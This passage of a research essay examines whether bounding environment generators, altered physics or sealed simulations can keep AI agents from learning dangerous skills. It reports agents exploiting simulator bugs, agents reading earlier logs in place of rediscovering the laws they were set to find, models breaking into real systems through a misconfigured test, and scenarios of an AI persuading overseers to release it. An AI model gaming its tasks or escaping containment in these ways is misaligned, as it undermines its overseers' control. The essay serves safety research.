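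Quality checks don't fill this gap. Li and colleagues find that developers assess generated environments for correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real world. An environment could do well on all four and still lie outside its permitted domain. Rewarding diversity even pushes a generator towards the edges of the space available to it.

### Simple rules that can compute anything

The small grammar allowed a great deal because its parts combined in so many ways. A deeper reason a short description can allow a great deal is that very simple rules can support universal computation, the ability to carry out any calculation any computer can.

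The best-known example is the Game of Life, which John Conway devised in 1970. It takes place on an unlimited grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. Every other cell dies or stays dead. These rules fit in a few lines of code, but with the right starting pattern the grid can run any program. Elwyn Berlekamp, Conway and Richard Guy published an argument for this in 1982, and in 2000 Paul Rendell built a working Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, inside the game.

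Commercial games can have the same property without anyone intending it. Alex Churchill, Stella Biderman and Austin Herrick showed in 2019 that the card game Magic: The Gathering can carry out any computation. They found a legal arrangement of cards in which the rules force every move, and those moves carry out the steps of a Turing machine. Limiting environments to card games would therefore still allow one that can carry out any computation.

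Playing Magic does not teach an agent everything a computer can calculate. Someone could in principle encode a chemistry simulation in the Game of Life, but the agent would see flickering cells and have no indication that they stood for molecules. Such practice seems unlikely to help in a laboratory. Universal computation matters more for the developer, because it limits what anyone can find out about an environment by examining its rules.

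### What a checker can decide

When a generator can write environments as arbitrary code, no program can always decide correctly whether an environment contains an excluded task. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which covers any property that depends on what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

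Suppose a checker could always determine whether an environment contains the excluded task. For any program P, we could write an environment where the agent plays cards while P runs in the background. If P finishes, the environment switches from cards to the excluded task. This environment contains the excluded task exactly when P eventually stops, so the checker could determine whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so no such checker can exist.

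The theorem leaves a developer with several options. One is to use a checker that accepts only programs it can show to be safe. It will reject some harmless environments, including ones with useful tasks, but a generator can always write more.

A developer can also describe environments in a language, such as XLand's grammar, that lets software check their important properties. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* measures how competitive a game is by taking the combinations of true and false predicates that reward at least one player and computing the share that leave another player with nothing. Hide-and-seek scores 1, and a game in which both players have the same goal scores 0. With two players and at most nine predicates in each goal, software has to examine at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, which takes a moment. A designer who wanted to exclude competition could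 run this test on every game. No test for arbitrary Python code could be both as general and as reliable.

Time limits help too. The trick with program P works only because P might run forever, whereas an XLand episode ends after 900 steps. If an environment has a fixed number of steps and each step has to finish within a set time, a checker can in principle try everything the agent might do, but in practice there may be far too much to try. With six possible actions at each step, 100 steps allow about 10⁷⁸ sequences. The checker can avoid this by checking situations instead of sequences, since many sequences lead to the same situation. The maze checks of Sygkounas and colleagues, for example, search the squares of the grid for a route to the goal, and a grid has few squares even when it has a huge number of routes.

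All of these checks need a precise definition of the property they test for. "Both players can never be rewarded at once" is precise, but no restriction on the programming language will give a precise definition of "teaches the agent to manipulate people". For the exclusions that people care about most, the lack of a precise definition is probably a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem.

### When the environment contains more than its designer specified

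A designer's rules permit certain environments, but the agent trains in the one that actually runs, which can differ from what the designer specified. That environment includes every fault in the simulator and everything else the agent's actions can affect, whether or not the designer intended it.

The classic case is OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, in which teams of simulated agents played in rooms with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes, and the seekers learned to use the ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could use them.

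The seekers next surprised the researchers by learning to climb onto a box, hold on to it and ride it across the room to look down into a shelter. They could do this because an agent moved by applying a force to its own body, and the simulator applied that force whether or not the agent was standing on the floor. In other runs, hiders exploited collision errors in the simulator to push ramps out of the play area, and seekers used a ramp against a wall to launch themselves into the air.

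None of these moves required a new kind of environment. A developer who compared every room with the permitted list would have found nothing wrong, because the extra possibilities came from the physics all the rooms shared. Training also makes such faults more likely to matter, because an agent that gets more reward by using one learns to use it again. The generator can therefore appear to satisfy G ⊆ B while the agent practises something outside B.

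When a generator writes code, the program it produces can also reach parts of the computer that have nothing to do with the simulated world. Sygkounas and colleagues run their environments with Python's exec command, which gives a program the same access to the machine as the software that started it, unless the developer restricts that access.

The largest gap in a bound is a connection between a supposedly closed environment and the outside world. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests they had been instructed to treat as simulations, after a misconfiguration connected the tests to the internet. Inspecting a generator's code would not reveal this kind of misconfiguration, so developers have to enforce and test limits on the network and the host machine separately.

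## How does a bound change what the search discovers?

A search inside a tight bound eventually runs out of new things to find. This is a drawback for developers who want steady progress, though it may reassure people who worry about where that progress leads. A looser bound excludes only some of the tasks that lead to a skill, so the search may still reach that skill through others.

### Running out of novelty

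Hughes and colleagues add a time limit to their definition of open-endedness. A system is finitely open-ended, with horizon τ, if it stays novel and learnable to an observer at all times before τ. It is infinitely open-ended if this holds however large τ is.

Hughes and colleagues' main example is AdA, the agent that DeepMind trained in XLand 2.0. AdA plays each task several times in a row and remembers its earlier attempts, so it can work out hidden rules by trial and error. Hughes and colleagues say that someone watching its training would see new abilities for about a month before novelty starts to level off. They think that with ten times as much computation, AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended.

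The bound is only part of the reason. Hughes and colleagues blame the limited size of AdA's neural network as well as the limited richness of the tasks, and they note that either a larger network or richer tasks let the agent handle a wider range of environments.

An agent that has plateaued can still be capable. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that, after training, AdA could solve difficult, unfamiliar tasks within minutes, without further changes to its network, and adapted about as fast as trained human players.

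AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, became superhuman within a much tighter bound. It beat the best professionals with moves they would rarely play. People improved by studying its games, but AlphaGo went on to find strategies that beat players who had learned from its earlier games. Hughes and colleagues therefore count it as open-ended to human observers. Go has a finite number of positions, so the novelty must eventually end, but human players are nowhere near that point.

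Restricting AlphaGo to Go limited the range of its skills but did little to limit their level. Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo a narrow superhuman intelligence, and point out that this kind of self-play can't by itself produce science that combines insights from different fields. A developer may be happy with narrow superhuman skill at Go, but the same level of skill at programming or negotiation could be dangerous in itself.

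Novelty also runs out sooner in a domain with less to find. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading harder and harder Wikipedia articles. If the reader sticks to elliptic curve cryptography, the novelty ends once they have understood the few articles on it. But people still make discoveries in such narrow fields by reasoning and experimenting.

### A wider encoding for POET

To test the effect of loosening a bound, POET's designers replaced the list of obstacle parameters with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020, *Enhanced POET*). The first networks are so simple that they produce flat or sloping ground. Mutations then add units and connections, and because the network can keep growing, it can in theory produce any landscape.

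To compare the two encodings, the researchers needed a way to measure whether a system was still producing anything new. They proposed ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An environment counts if it meets two conditions:

- It is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents that the run has produced so far, including retired ones.
- The system eventually solves it.

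The first condition excludes courses that earlier agents can already handle, and the second excludes impossible ones.

Wang and colleagues ran each version of POET five times. At first the two counts rose at a similar rate. The original version's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while the enhanced version's kept rising almost in a straight line until the runs ended at 60,000. Its growth slowed slightly after 30,000, which they attributed to harder courses taking longer to learn.

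The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding, because the enhanced version also changed the algorithm. It measured a course's novelty by how the agents ranked on it, and it applied a stricter test before moving an agent to another course. But Wang and colleagues also tested each change with the old encoding. The new novelty measure produced courses as varied and difficult as the original's but used 82% more computation. The stricter test also matched the original, using 20% less computation. Since neither change made the courses more varied or difficult under the old encoding, the new encoding is the most likely reason that the count kept rising.

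Wang and colleagues still expect the count to flatten eventually, because the agent's body is now the limit. The wider encoding can produce any landscape, but the walker keeps the same two legs, so at some point there will be no new kind of landscape that it can cross.

Widening the bound also left the domain unchanged, since every course still involved walking. ANNECS counts courses, so a rising count needn't mean that any one agent is becoming more versatile. When the researchers tested the agents from one run on its first 80 courses, no agent could solve most of them. A developer can therefore widen a bound and get a much longer search without necessarily getting more general agents.

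### Is there a trade-off between speed, novelty and safety?

If Sheth and colleagues are right that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety makes the third worse, gains like these should come with a loss in one of the three. They define speed as how fast a system produces new things, novelty as how original those things are, and safety as keeping to constraints and avoiding harm.

They assert the trade-off without proving it. The closest they come to a proof is deriving unpredictability from the definition of novelty. But an unpredictable product need not be harmful, and their own formula for risk includes a separate measure of harm. For example, nobody can predict exactly which course POET will produce next, but it will be a walking course.

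The main example is OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. Its public collection of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. Rapid growth and poor security occurred together, but without a slower or less inventive system for comparison, the example doesn't show that one caused the other.

Enhanced POET looks like a counterexample to the strict version of the claim. It produced more varied courses than the original POET and kept producing them for longer, and there was no reason to think the walkers had become more dangerous. Its stricter transfer test also saved computation without reducing variety. A trade-off seems more plausible when some of a system's possible outputs are harmful and people need time to check them. A bound that reliably excluded the harmful outputs would make the trade-off less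 severe.

### Many routes to one logic function

Whether a bound can keep a system from learning a skill depends partly on how many ways there are to learn it. The best-known experiment on this comes from evolutionary biology and uses digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used a system called Avida to study how these programs evolve complex abilities.

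Each program was a loop of instructions from a set of 26. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 15 for copying itself and 35 that did nothing. Each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into another, and each new program had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. A population held 3,600 programs. Each new program replaced its parent or a neighbour, so programs that copied themselves faster tended to take over the population.

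Programs ran faster if they performed logic functions on 32-bit strings. The instruction set had only one logic operation, NAND, which returns 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else, so programs had to build every other function out of NANDs. Performing a function that needed at least n NANDs multiplied a program's speed by 2ⁿ.

The hardest of the nine rewarded functions was EQU, short for "equals", which returns 1 wherever the two inputs have the same digit. It needs at least five NANDs, so performing it made a program run 32 times faster. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

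They then varied which of the eight simpler functions earned a reward:

| Simpler functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All but one or two | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| None | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 versions of the experiment, one for each function or pair of functions that the researchers could leave out. EQU evolved at least once in every version, so no single function or pair was essential. The drop from 46% to 34% may be due to chance (p = 0.076).

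The result in the last row is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0000000043). Those populations tried an average of 21.5 million different genomes each, compared with 12.2 million when all the functions earned rewards. They still failed, because selection did not preserve the simpler functions that a program could have built on.

The histories of the 23 successful populations also varied widely. Just before EQU appeared, the program that would produce it could perform four to eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven. Each simpler function was missing in at least one population. The route from the ancestor took 51 to 721 steps, although 16 mutations would have been enough in principle.

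Lenski and colleagues traced one population in full. EQU depended on 35 of the program's instructions, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. The mutation immediately before EQU had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. Anyone listing the steps towards EQU in advance would probably have left out that mutation.

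### When the target earns no reward

All these experiments rewarded EQU itself. But a safety bound would exclude both the dangerous task and some of the tasks leading to it, which would make the skill less likely to become established.

Lenski and colleagues' results give some idea of how much less likely this is. The mutation that produced EQU usually damaged something else, often a simpler function. Without a reward for EQU, that mutation would have put the program at a disadvantage in 20 of the 23 populations and at an advantage in the other three.

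*Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* describes a later experiment with programs that could already perform EQU and a simpler function. The researchers rewarded one of the two and counted how many of 100 populations lost the other. When they rewarded only the simpler function, OR or AND, all 100 populations lost EQU. When they rewarded only EQU, between one and three populations lost the simpler function. Penalising OR removed it from every population, but 53 of the 100 kept AND despite the penalty for it.

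Leaving a skill out therefore seems to work better when the skill is more complex than the permitted ones, and worse when it is part of one of them. For example, an agent has to find security holes in software before it can repair them, so a developer who permits repair tasks but leaves out tasks that only involve finding holes will still get an agent that can find them.

The conditions of a search can also matter more than the list of rewarded tasks. In *The Evolution of Digital Communities Under Limited Resources*, Walker (2012) repeated the experiment in a later version of Avida with all nine functions rewarded, and 67 of 200 populations evolved EQU. Walker then made each function worth less as more programs used it. This let different kinds of program coexist, and 167 of 200 populations evolved EQU.

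The first of these results, 34%, matches the rate that Lenski and colleagues found with one or two functions missing. The comparison is loose because the software had changed, but it fits the view that the missing functions made little difference. The second result is 84%, so changing how rewards were shared had a much larger effect than leaving out one or two functions. A developer who looks only at the list of permitted tasks would miss this effect.

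Walker also found that populations with moderate diversity evolved EQU more often even when it earned no reward. Excluding the target therefore makes it less likely to last, but doesn't guarantee that it never appears.

### Courses that only POET could solve

POET's control experiments tested a similar idea with neural networks. The agents that Wang and colleagues trained directly on POET's hard courses scored far below the pass mark because they learned to walk to the first difficult obstacle and stop, which avoided the penalty for falling.

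The researchers then tried their own curricula. An agent started on flat ground, and each time it scored 200 it moved to a course where some of the obstacles were one step closer to those in the target course. Each attempt could use as much computation as POET had used to solve the same course. The curricula often worked at the easiest of three difficulty levels but failed at the two harder ones. Transfers between courses were also essential, because POET solved no courses at the hardest level without them.

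*Enhanced POET* repeated the comparison on 15 courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. This time the curriculum raised the ground from flat to its full height in steps of 2%, and Wang and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. Both direct training and the curriculum could solve early courses but did much worse than POET on the later ones.

These comparisons favour POET because the researchers chose only courses that it had solved. Someone else could pick a course that POET would never reach, and its designers say it can't guarantee reaching any particular target. The experiments still show that an agent can fail at a task it practises directly if it hasn't had the right practice beforehand.

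That is encouraging for anyone who wants to block a skill by removing its stepping stones, but the researchers knew which course they wanted to reach, controlled every obstacle, and still couldn't lay out a path to it. A developer trying to block a skill would have to recognise every path to it, which is unlikely to be easier. Removing whole categories of obstacle may not be enough either, since POET reached very hard courses with only one type.

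### The cost of closing every route

Blocking a skill by leaving out simpler ones can require leaving out most of them. Suppose a program needs any four of the eight simpler functions before it can evolve EQU, four being the fewest that Lenski and colleagues saw. There are 70 ways to choose four functions from eight. Leaving out one function still leaves 35 ways, leaving out two leaves 15, three leaves 5, and four leaves 1. The researchers would therefore have to leave out five of the eight to block EQU.

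In general, if there are n stepping stones and any k of them are enough, a developer has to remove

n − k + 1

of them to block the skill. When k is small compared with n, that is nearly all of them, and the agent loses everything else it could have learned from them.

The real boundary for EQU could be elsewhere, since Lenski and colleagues did not test leaving between three and seven functions unrewarded, and some functions probably help more than others. But their results fit the general argument, because EQU still evolved when a few functions went unrewarded and failed to evolve only when none of the eight was rewarded.

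Excluding an unwanted skill weakens the wanted ones more when they have more in common with it. An agent trained to plan delivery routes loses almost nothing if its training leaves out chemistry altogether. But leaving out computer attacks would weaken an agent trained to write secure software, because much of the practice that helps with defence also helps with attack. In domains like this, partial exclusion is least reliable and complete exclusion does the most harm to the wanted skills.

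### Does evolution repeat itself?

All this assumes that a search that loses one route to an ability will usually find another. Evidence from repeated evolution supports this assumption for some abilities but not others.

In 1988 Lenski started an experiment in which 12 colonies of bacteria descended from the same ancestor evolve separately. Discover (2005) reported that after 35,000 generations all 12 reproduced almost twice as fast as their ancestor, and their cells had doubled in size. If Lenski had blocked one way of reproducing faster, the bacteria would probably have evolved another.

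In 2008, however, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported a rarer ability in the same experiment. After more than 31,000 generations, one of the 12 populations had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. When the researchers restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only from later samples, which suggests that it depended on particular earlier mutations.

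Rare abilities can also evolve in digital organisms. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) describes a single population that evolved a way to count its steps, although counting was only indirectly useful to it.

For abilities like these, removing the right early step might work, but it is hard to know which step that is. Blount and colleagues could look for it only because the ability had already appeared and they had kept frozen samples from before it did.

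A low success rate also gives less protection than it seems to, because a developer can run a search many times and keep the best agent. If a skill appears in a proportion p of runs, the chance that it appears at least once in N independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

At the rates Lenski and colleagues found, four runs give a 91% chance of at least one success when all the simpler functions are rewarded, and an 82% chance when one or two are not. Even a skill that appears in one run in 12 on average has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in 12 runs.

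### From logic functions to trained agents

The Avida results show that partial exclusion can fail, but we can learn little about AI systems from the percentages. All nine logic functions are built from the same operation, so practice at one is unusually likely to help with another. Most pairs of real tasks have less in common, and practice at walking over rough ground, for example, is unlikely to help an agent write a computer virus.

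Avida's programs also change by random mutation and cannot detect that a useful step is missing. A language-model agent can sometimes work out what it lacks and practise it within a permitted task, so it would overcome gaps in the curriculum more easily.

The starting point probably matters most. The ancestor in Lenski's experiment could only copy itself, and the agents in POET's control experiments began as untrained networks, so both depended on their environments for every stepping stone. A pretrained model already has many of those stepping stones, and removing the matching tasks from the generator doesn't remove that knowledge. EQU never evolved when the simpler functions earned no reward, but this is weak evidence that a similar bound would hold back a language model.

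## Do simplified or altered physics keep skills inside the simulation?

A developer who can't list every task that leads to a dangerous skill could instead change the world the agent trains in. An agent trained under different laws of physics, or in a simulated society without computers, might learn skills that are useless in the real world. The idea is older than most environment generators, and its early supporters intended it for AI more intelligent than people.

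### A world that leaks nothing

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed the idea in a 2009 talk and developed it in a paper the next year. He was considering the singularity, a hypothetical runaway process in which each generation of AI systems designs a more intelligent one. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), an account of the talk, lists the four routes to AI he discussed: direct programming, brain emulation, learning and simulated evolution. Chalmers thought simulated evolution was the most likely to succeed. Evolution needs a world to take place in, and if people build that world inside a computer, they can watch what happens there.

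His procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Create the AI in a virtual world whose laws offer no action that leads out of it.
2. Don't communicate with the AI, and give it no information about us. An AI that had read human texts could learn enough psychology to persuade the people watching to release it.
3. Study its behaviour and its internal processing in many different settings.
4. If it seems benign, remove the barriers gradually, starting with limited communication. If it doesn't, leave it in isolation or slow the simulation down. Chalmers thought that switching off a world of conscious AI systems would be a form of genocide.

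Chalmers conceded that a perfectly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI that has no effect on us is no use to us. Merely observing the AI lets information out. Some information also gets in, because people design the world and the AI can draw conclusions from the design. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would, and he defended the method only for earlier, weaker systems.

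He also suggested giving the world simple physics and running the agents' minds as separate programs. This saves computation, and agents would be unable to find and improve their own brains by examining their bodies. POET's walkers already have this separation, because the networks that control them are not part of the obstacle courses. Zhang and colleagues' coding agents lack it, since their task is to rewrite their own code.

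### Simboxes

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, sketched a similar plan in *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010) and developed it in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). A simbox, or simulation sandbox, is a simulated world for testing AI designs. Developers would measure how capable a design becomes and how altruistic it is, meaning how much it helps other agents get what they want.

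The agents start knowing nothing and grow up in a low-tech historical or fantasy world, where magic takes the place of technology. Magic is a hard intellectual puzzle that gives them dangerous powers, so the judges can see how they use power without teaching them any real engineering. In one possible final test, the winning agent must either give up its own life to revive all the others or leave them dead and rule permanently.

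Human judges watch the agents and read their inner monologues, but the agents never learn their scores. When a risky agent's test is over, only its score leaves the simbox. Developers would then train a successful design again outside the simbox. Because the finished AI learns from our world, the simbox doesn't permanently limit what it can do.

Cannell argues that training data completely limits what a real agent can do. Someone with Einstein's gifts, raised in a village around 400 BCE, might at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato. But he also says the exact physics of a simbox matters little, because intelligence "transcends physics" and a good learner can pick up the laws of whatever world it is in. Together, these claims suggest that an agent's knowledge would be confined to the simulation, but its ability to learn would carry over to other worlds.

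One reader of the 2010 post expected the AI to talk its creators into releasing it. Cannell replied that an agent that does not believe it has creators would not try to persuade them. Another reader argued that a convincing world would have to develop from very simple beginnings, which would take too much computation, and that intelligent inhabitants would notice any shortcuts. Cannell answered that their senses would have developed inside the simulation, so its approximations would look normal to them.

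An agent can exploit faults in its simulator just by finding that an odd action works, which weakens this second reply. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents did so without any concept of a simulation.

In *Blog post review* (2022), a reader found parts of the plan very interesting but worried that making the simulation realistic enough to test altruism would also make it easier to escape.

### How much can an agent infer from inside?

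The best-known argument against hiding the outside world is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the story, humans with an average IQ of 140 live in a simulation. The beings who run it send them a picture by making the stars flicker, which takes about a month and a half to transmit roughly 4.2 million bits. A second picture arrives ten years later, then a third. From these few pictures, the humans work out the physics of the senders' universe, which has five spatial dimensions. They eventually learn how the senders think, talk their way onto the senders' internet and build tiny machines in the senders' world. The whole conversation lasts three days for the senders.

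Yudkowsky argues that people use their observations very inefficiently. In theory, each new bit can rule out, on average, up to half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so 20 bits could pick out one hypothesis from about a million. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

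titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, disputed this claim in 2023. Newton's law says that masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side show no visible attraction. If each weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. That would move each apple about a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds. (titotal's own distance is about ten times smaller because of a slip in dividing by the mass, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times as much force. To measure the attraction, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball and apparatus built for the purpose.

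The disagreement is easier to see in terms of Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses A and B:

new odds = old odds × P(frames | A) / P(frames | B)

If both laws predict the same frames, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how many frames the agent sees or how intelligent it is. The agent needs an observation for which the laws make different predictions.

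titotal then reveals that the apple and the grass in the article's pictures are computer graphics, and that the code behind them contains neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity. No amount of intelligence could find those laws in the images, because they had no part in producing them.

This point holds for any simulated world. Let W be the facts about our world, S the simulator's program and O everything the agent observes. If our world affects the agent's observations only through the program, then

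I(W; O) ≤ I(W; S)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. The agent can't learn more about our world than the program contains, however intelligent it is. Cannell made much the same point in 2010 when he noted that Yudkowsky's story depends on the senders revealing themselves. In his plan, information enters only once, when people build the world.

The limit may still let an agent learn a lot, because a program can contain a great deal of information. Cannell's simplest simbox is a text adventure in which a language model describes what happens, and modern language models are trained on a large part of the internet. An agent that questioned the right character might therefore learn about computers.

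### Can an agent be kept ignorant of modern technology?

Simbox agents are supposed to begin without modern knowledge, but a pretrained model has plenty of it. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a model to act as though it lived in an earlier period doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is connected to a question only by cause and effect.

A developer can instead train a new model on old text. Talkie, one of the largest such models, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1930. Its developers had to extract the text from scanned pages, and they avoided modern AI models for this because such models can insert present-day facts into old documents.

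*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this kind of leak using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. It measures how well several historical models predict descriptions of the events, and also asks the models about them. The models' prediction errors began to rise around their cutoff dates and were higher for later events, as one would hope. But even a correct answer about an early event may come from a modern account that got into the training text.

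The cutoff greatly reduces the amount of training data. Qwen3, a family of language models from 2025, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, well over a hundred times as many as Talkie. The cutoff also leaves in dangerous knowledge from before that date. Talkie's sources include patents and scientific journals, and chemists were making explosives and poison gas long before 1930.

### Making reality one more variation

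The best evidence on whether skills learned in simulation transfer to the real world comes from robotics, where researchers want them to transfer. Simulators get details such as friction and motor delays slightly wrong, so a robot that relies on the simulator's exact values tends to fail in reality. Researchers call this the reality gap.

Domain randomisation is a common way to cross it. Instead of trying to make one perfect simulator, researchers vary the physical constants from one episode to the next. If ξ stands for a set of constants and J(π, ξ) for the expected total reward of policy π in a world with those constants, training looks for

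max over π of 𝔼[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

The researchers draw the constants from the distribution p(ξ). If p(ξ) is wide enough to include the real values, the real world is one more variation of the simulation.

Skills can transfer to the real world from simulations with unrealistic appearances as well as unrealistic forces. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects with an accuracy of about 1.5 cm.

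A well-known example is the robot hand that OpenAI taught to manipulate a Rubik's cube in 2019. A conventional algorithm chose the turns, and a neural network trained entirely in simulation moved the fingers. Training began with a fixed value for each simulation parameter, such as the size of the cube or the friction of the fingers. Whenever the network did well at the edge of a parameter's current range, the software widened that range. This procedure, called automatic domain randomisation, is a small environment generator.

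On the real hand, a network trained with manually chosen randomisation ranges averaged about two successful steps out of the 43 needed for the hardest scramble. The network with the most automatic randomisation, which had also trained for longer, averaged about 27. It finished the hardest scramble in 20% of attempts and an easier 15-turn scramble in 60%. The hand also coped with a rubber glove and with fingers tied together, neither of which was in its training.

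The network had a memory and seems to have used its first few moves to identify what sort of world it was in. When the researchers erased that memory partway through, the hand slowed down and then recovered.

In 2025, Robin Ferede and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found the same effect when they trained neural networks in simulation to fly racing drones. Networks trained without randomisation failed on real drones. More randomisation made the flying more robust but slower, and one network trained with wide randomisation could control two quite different drones.

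Altered physics may therefore not confine an agent, because a generator that varies its physics widely can prepare the agent for real laws that no single simulated world gets right. Rewarding the generator for variety makes such wide variation more likely. A developer who relies on altered physics would have to fix the constants, or at least keep the real values well outside their range.

Some newer systems replace the simulator with a learned world model, a predictive neural network whose physics comes from the recordings it is trained on. Training one on videos of our world therefore brings our physics into the simulation. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) was trained on more than a million hours of internet video and less than 62 hours of robot video. In labs that were not in its training data, robot arms used its predictions to plan their movements, and they picked up and placed unfamiliar objects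 in 65–80% of attempts.

Skills learned in a world model can also transfer to a world with unusual physics. Dreamer 4 (2025), a system from Google DeepMind, learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, and its agent practised only inside that model. The agent then obtained diamonds in the real game, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, but it succeeded in fewer than 1% of games.

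### Learning mechanics in general

Kinetix, which Michael Matthews, Michael Beukman and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the physics fixed and varies nearly everything else. Its generator assembles two-dimensional scenes from circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. The agent's goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Depending on the scene, the agent might have to drive a car, swing an arm or fire a thruster at the right moment.

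After training on tens of millions of random scenes, the agent could solve some hand-designed scenes it had never seen. With further practice on particular scenes, it did much better than agents that started from scratch, and it solved some that agents with ordinary training never solved. All the scenes ran in one physics engine, so the results are evidence that skills transfer between machines, but not between different physical laws. They still show that a very simple world can teach an agent mechanics in general.

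*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British government research funder ARIA, tested language-model agents in five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth. The agents had simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to propose hypotheses, run experiments and submit a theory.

In the best of three attempts per world, an agent using GPT-5.5 found all five laws in the chemistry world and all but one in a world about cause and effect. An agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash found every law in the cause-and-effect world but only two in the chemistry world. Neither agent found more than three of the five laws in the ecology, physics or genetics world. The scoring didn't penalise wrong laws, so these figures may overstate how well the agents did, but newer models did much better than older ones.

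These models learned from our world and then investigated alien ones. A simulated agent would have to do the reverse, but the results still suggest that the skill of running experiments doesn't depend on particular physical laws. DeepMind's XLand 2.0 agent practised a simple form of this skill when it worked out hidden production rules.

The experiment also illustrates how hard it is to keep information out. In early runs, agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of rediscovering the laws, until ARIA isolated each run. This matters because the mutual information limit holds only if the program is the agent's sole source of information about our world.

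### The dilemma

Skills learned in a simulation with physics close to ours transfer to the real world because they are useful here, so moving the physics far from ours weakens both the transfer and the usefulness. Cannell faced this problem in 2010 when he considered simulated worlds in which computers lag far behind ours. Such worlds would make it harder for the agents to discover that they were in a simulation, but too many changes would leave the agents less able to help develop real technology.

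Clune suggests rewarding an environment generator for worlds that agents trained in earlier worlds learn faster than untrained agents do. This sharpens the dilemma, because the reward favours worlds that share laws and selects for skills that carry over between worlds, which someone relying on altered physics wants to avoid.

Altered physics contains some skills better than others. Walking depends on gravity and friction, and mixing explosives depends on chemistry, so practice at either under invented laws could be much less useful in the real world. Deceiving a rival or planning several moves ahead depends much less on physics, and an agent that learned to do so in a world with strange gravity could probably do so in ours. Altered physics therefore gives the least protection against manipulation and computer attacks, two of the skills people most want to exclude.

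Clune expects a general AI, one that can learn anything, to adapt to our world because he thinks a slow and wasteful search can produce a fast learner, as evolution produced people. A doctor can learn to recognise a new disease from a few cases, and Clune expects a general AI to learn as quickly. He admits that such an AI might be alien to us, but thinks we could learn to communicate with it.

The argument assumes that the simulated worlds have prepared the agent for a world like ours. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible problems, every learning algorithm does equally well on cases it hasn't seen. An agent learns quickly only when its expectations fit its environment, so one trained in worlds without solid objects might be very slow to learn about furniture. The assumption becomes less safe as the training worlds differ more from ours.

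Clune's argument also assumes that the agent gets a chance to learn in the real world. It needs suitable observations, as titotal's apple example shows, and for most physical skills it also needs to act and see the results. A developer can withhold that chance during training, but deploying the agent in the real world usually provides it. If Clune is right about general learners, altered physics mainly adds a delay between the agent's release and when it becomes competent there.

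### Two simulators

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed using two independent simulators to study questions such as how long that delay would be. The agent trains in the less accurate simulator, and the more accurate one stands in for reality. This would be cheaper than testing skills in reality, which takes a physical robot and, for a generator like POET, someone to build its obstacle courses by hand. With POET, researchers could change some of the physical constants in the walking simulator, or rebuild the courses in a more realistic physics engine. They would then transfer the walkers and perhaps let them adapt.

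Ecoffet and colleagues wanted to find out when transfer fails, because they thought that many near-term risks of open-ended search would come from agents that work in simulation and then fail unexpectedly in reality. A developer who relies on altered physics could run the same experiment hoping for failure. The walker's score on arrival would show how much of its skill works immediately. To measure the delay, the developer would also train a new walker from scratch in the second simulator and compare

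saving = 1 − (training the transferred walker needs) / (training the new walker needs)

where both walkers train until they reach the same score. If a new walker needs 1,000 rounds of training and the transferred one needs 100, the saving is 90%, and the altered physics has held back very little even if the transferred walker fell over at first.

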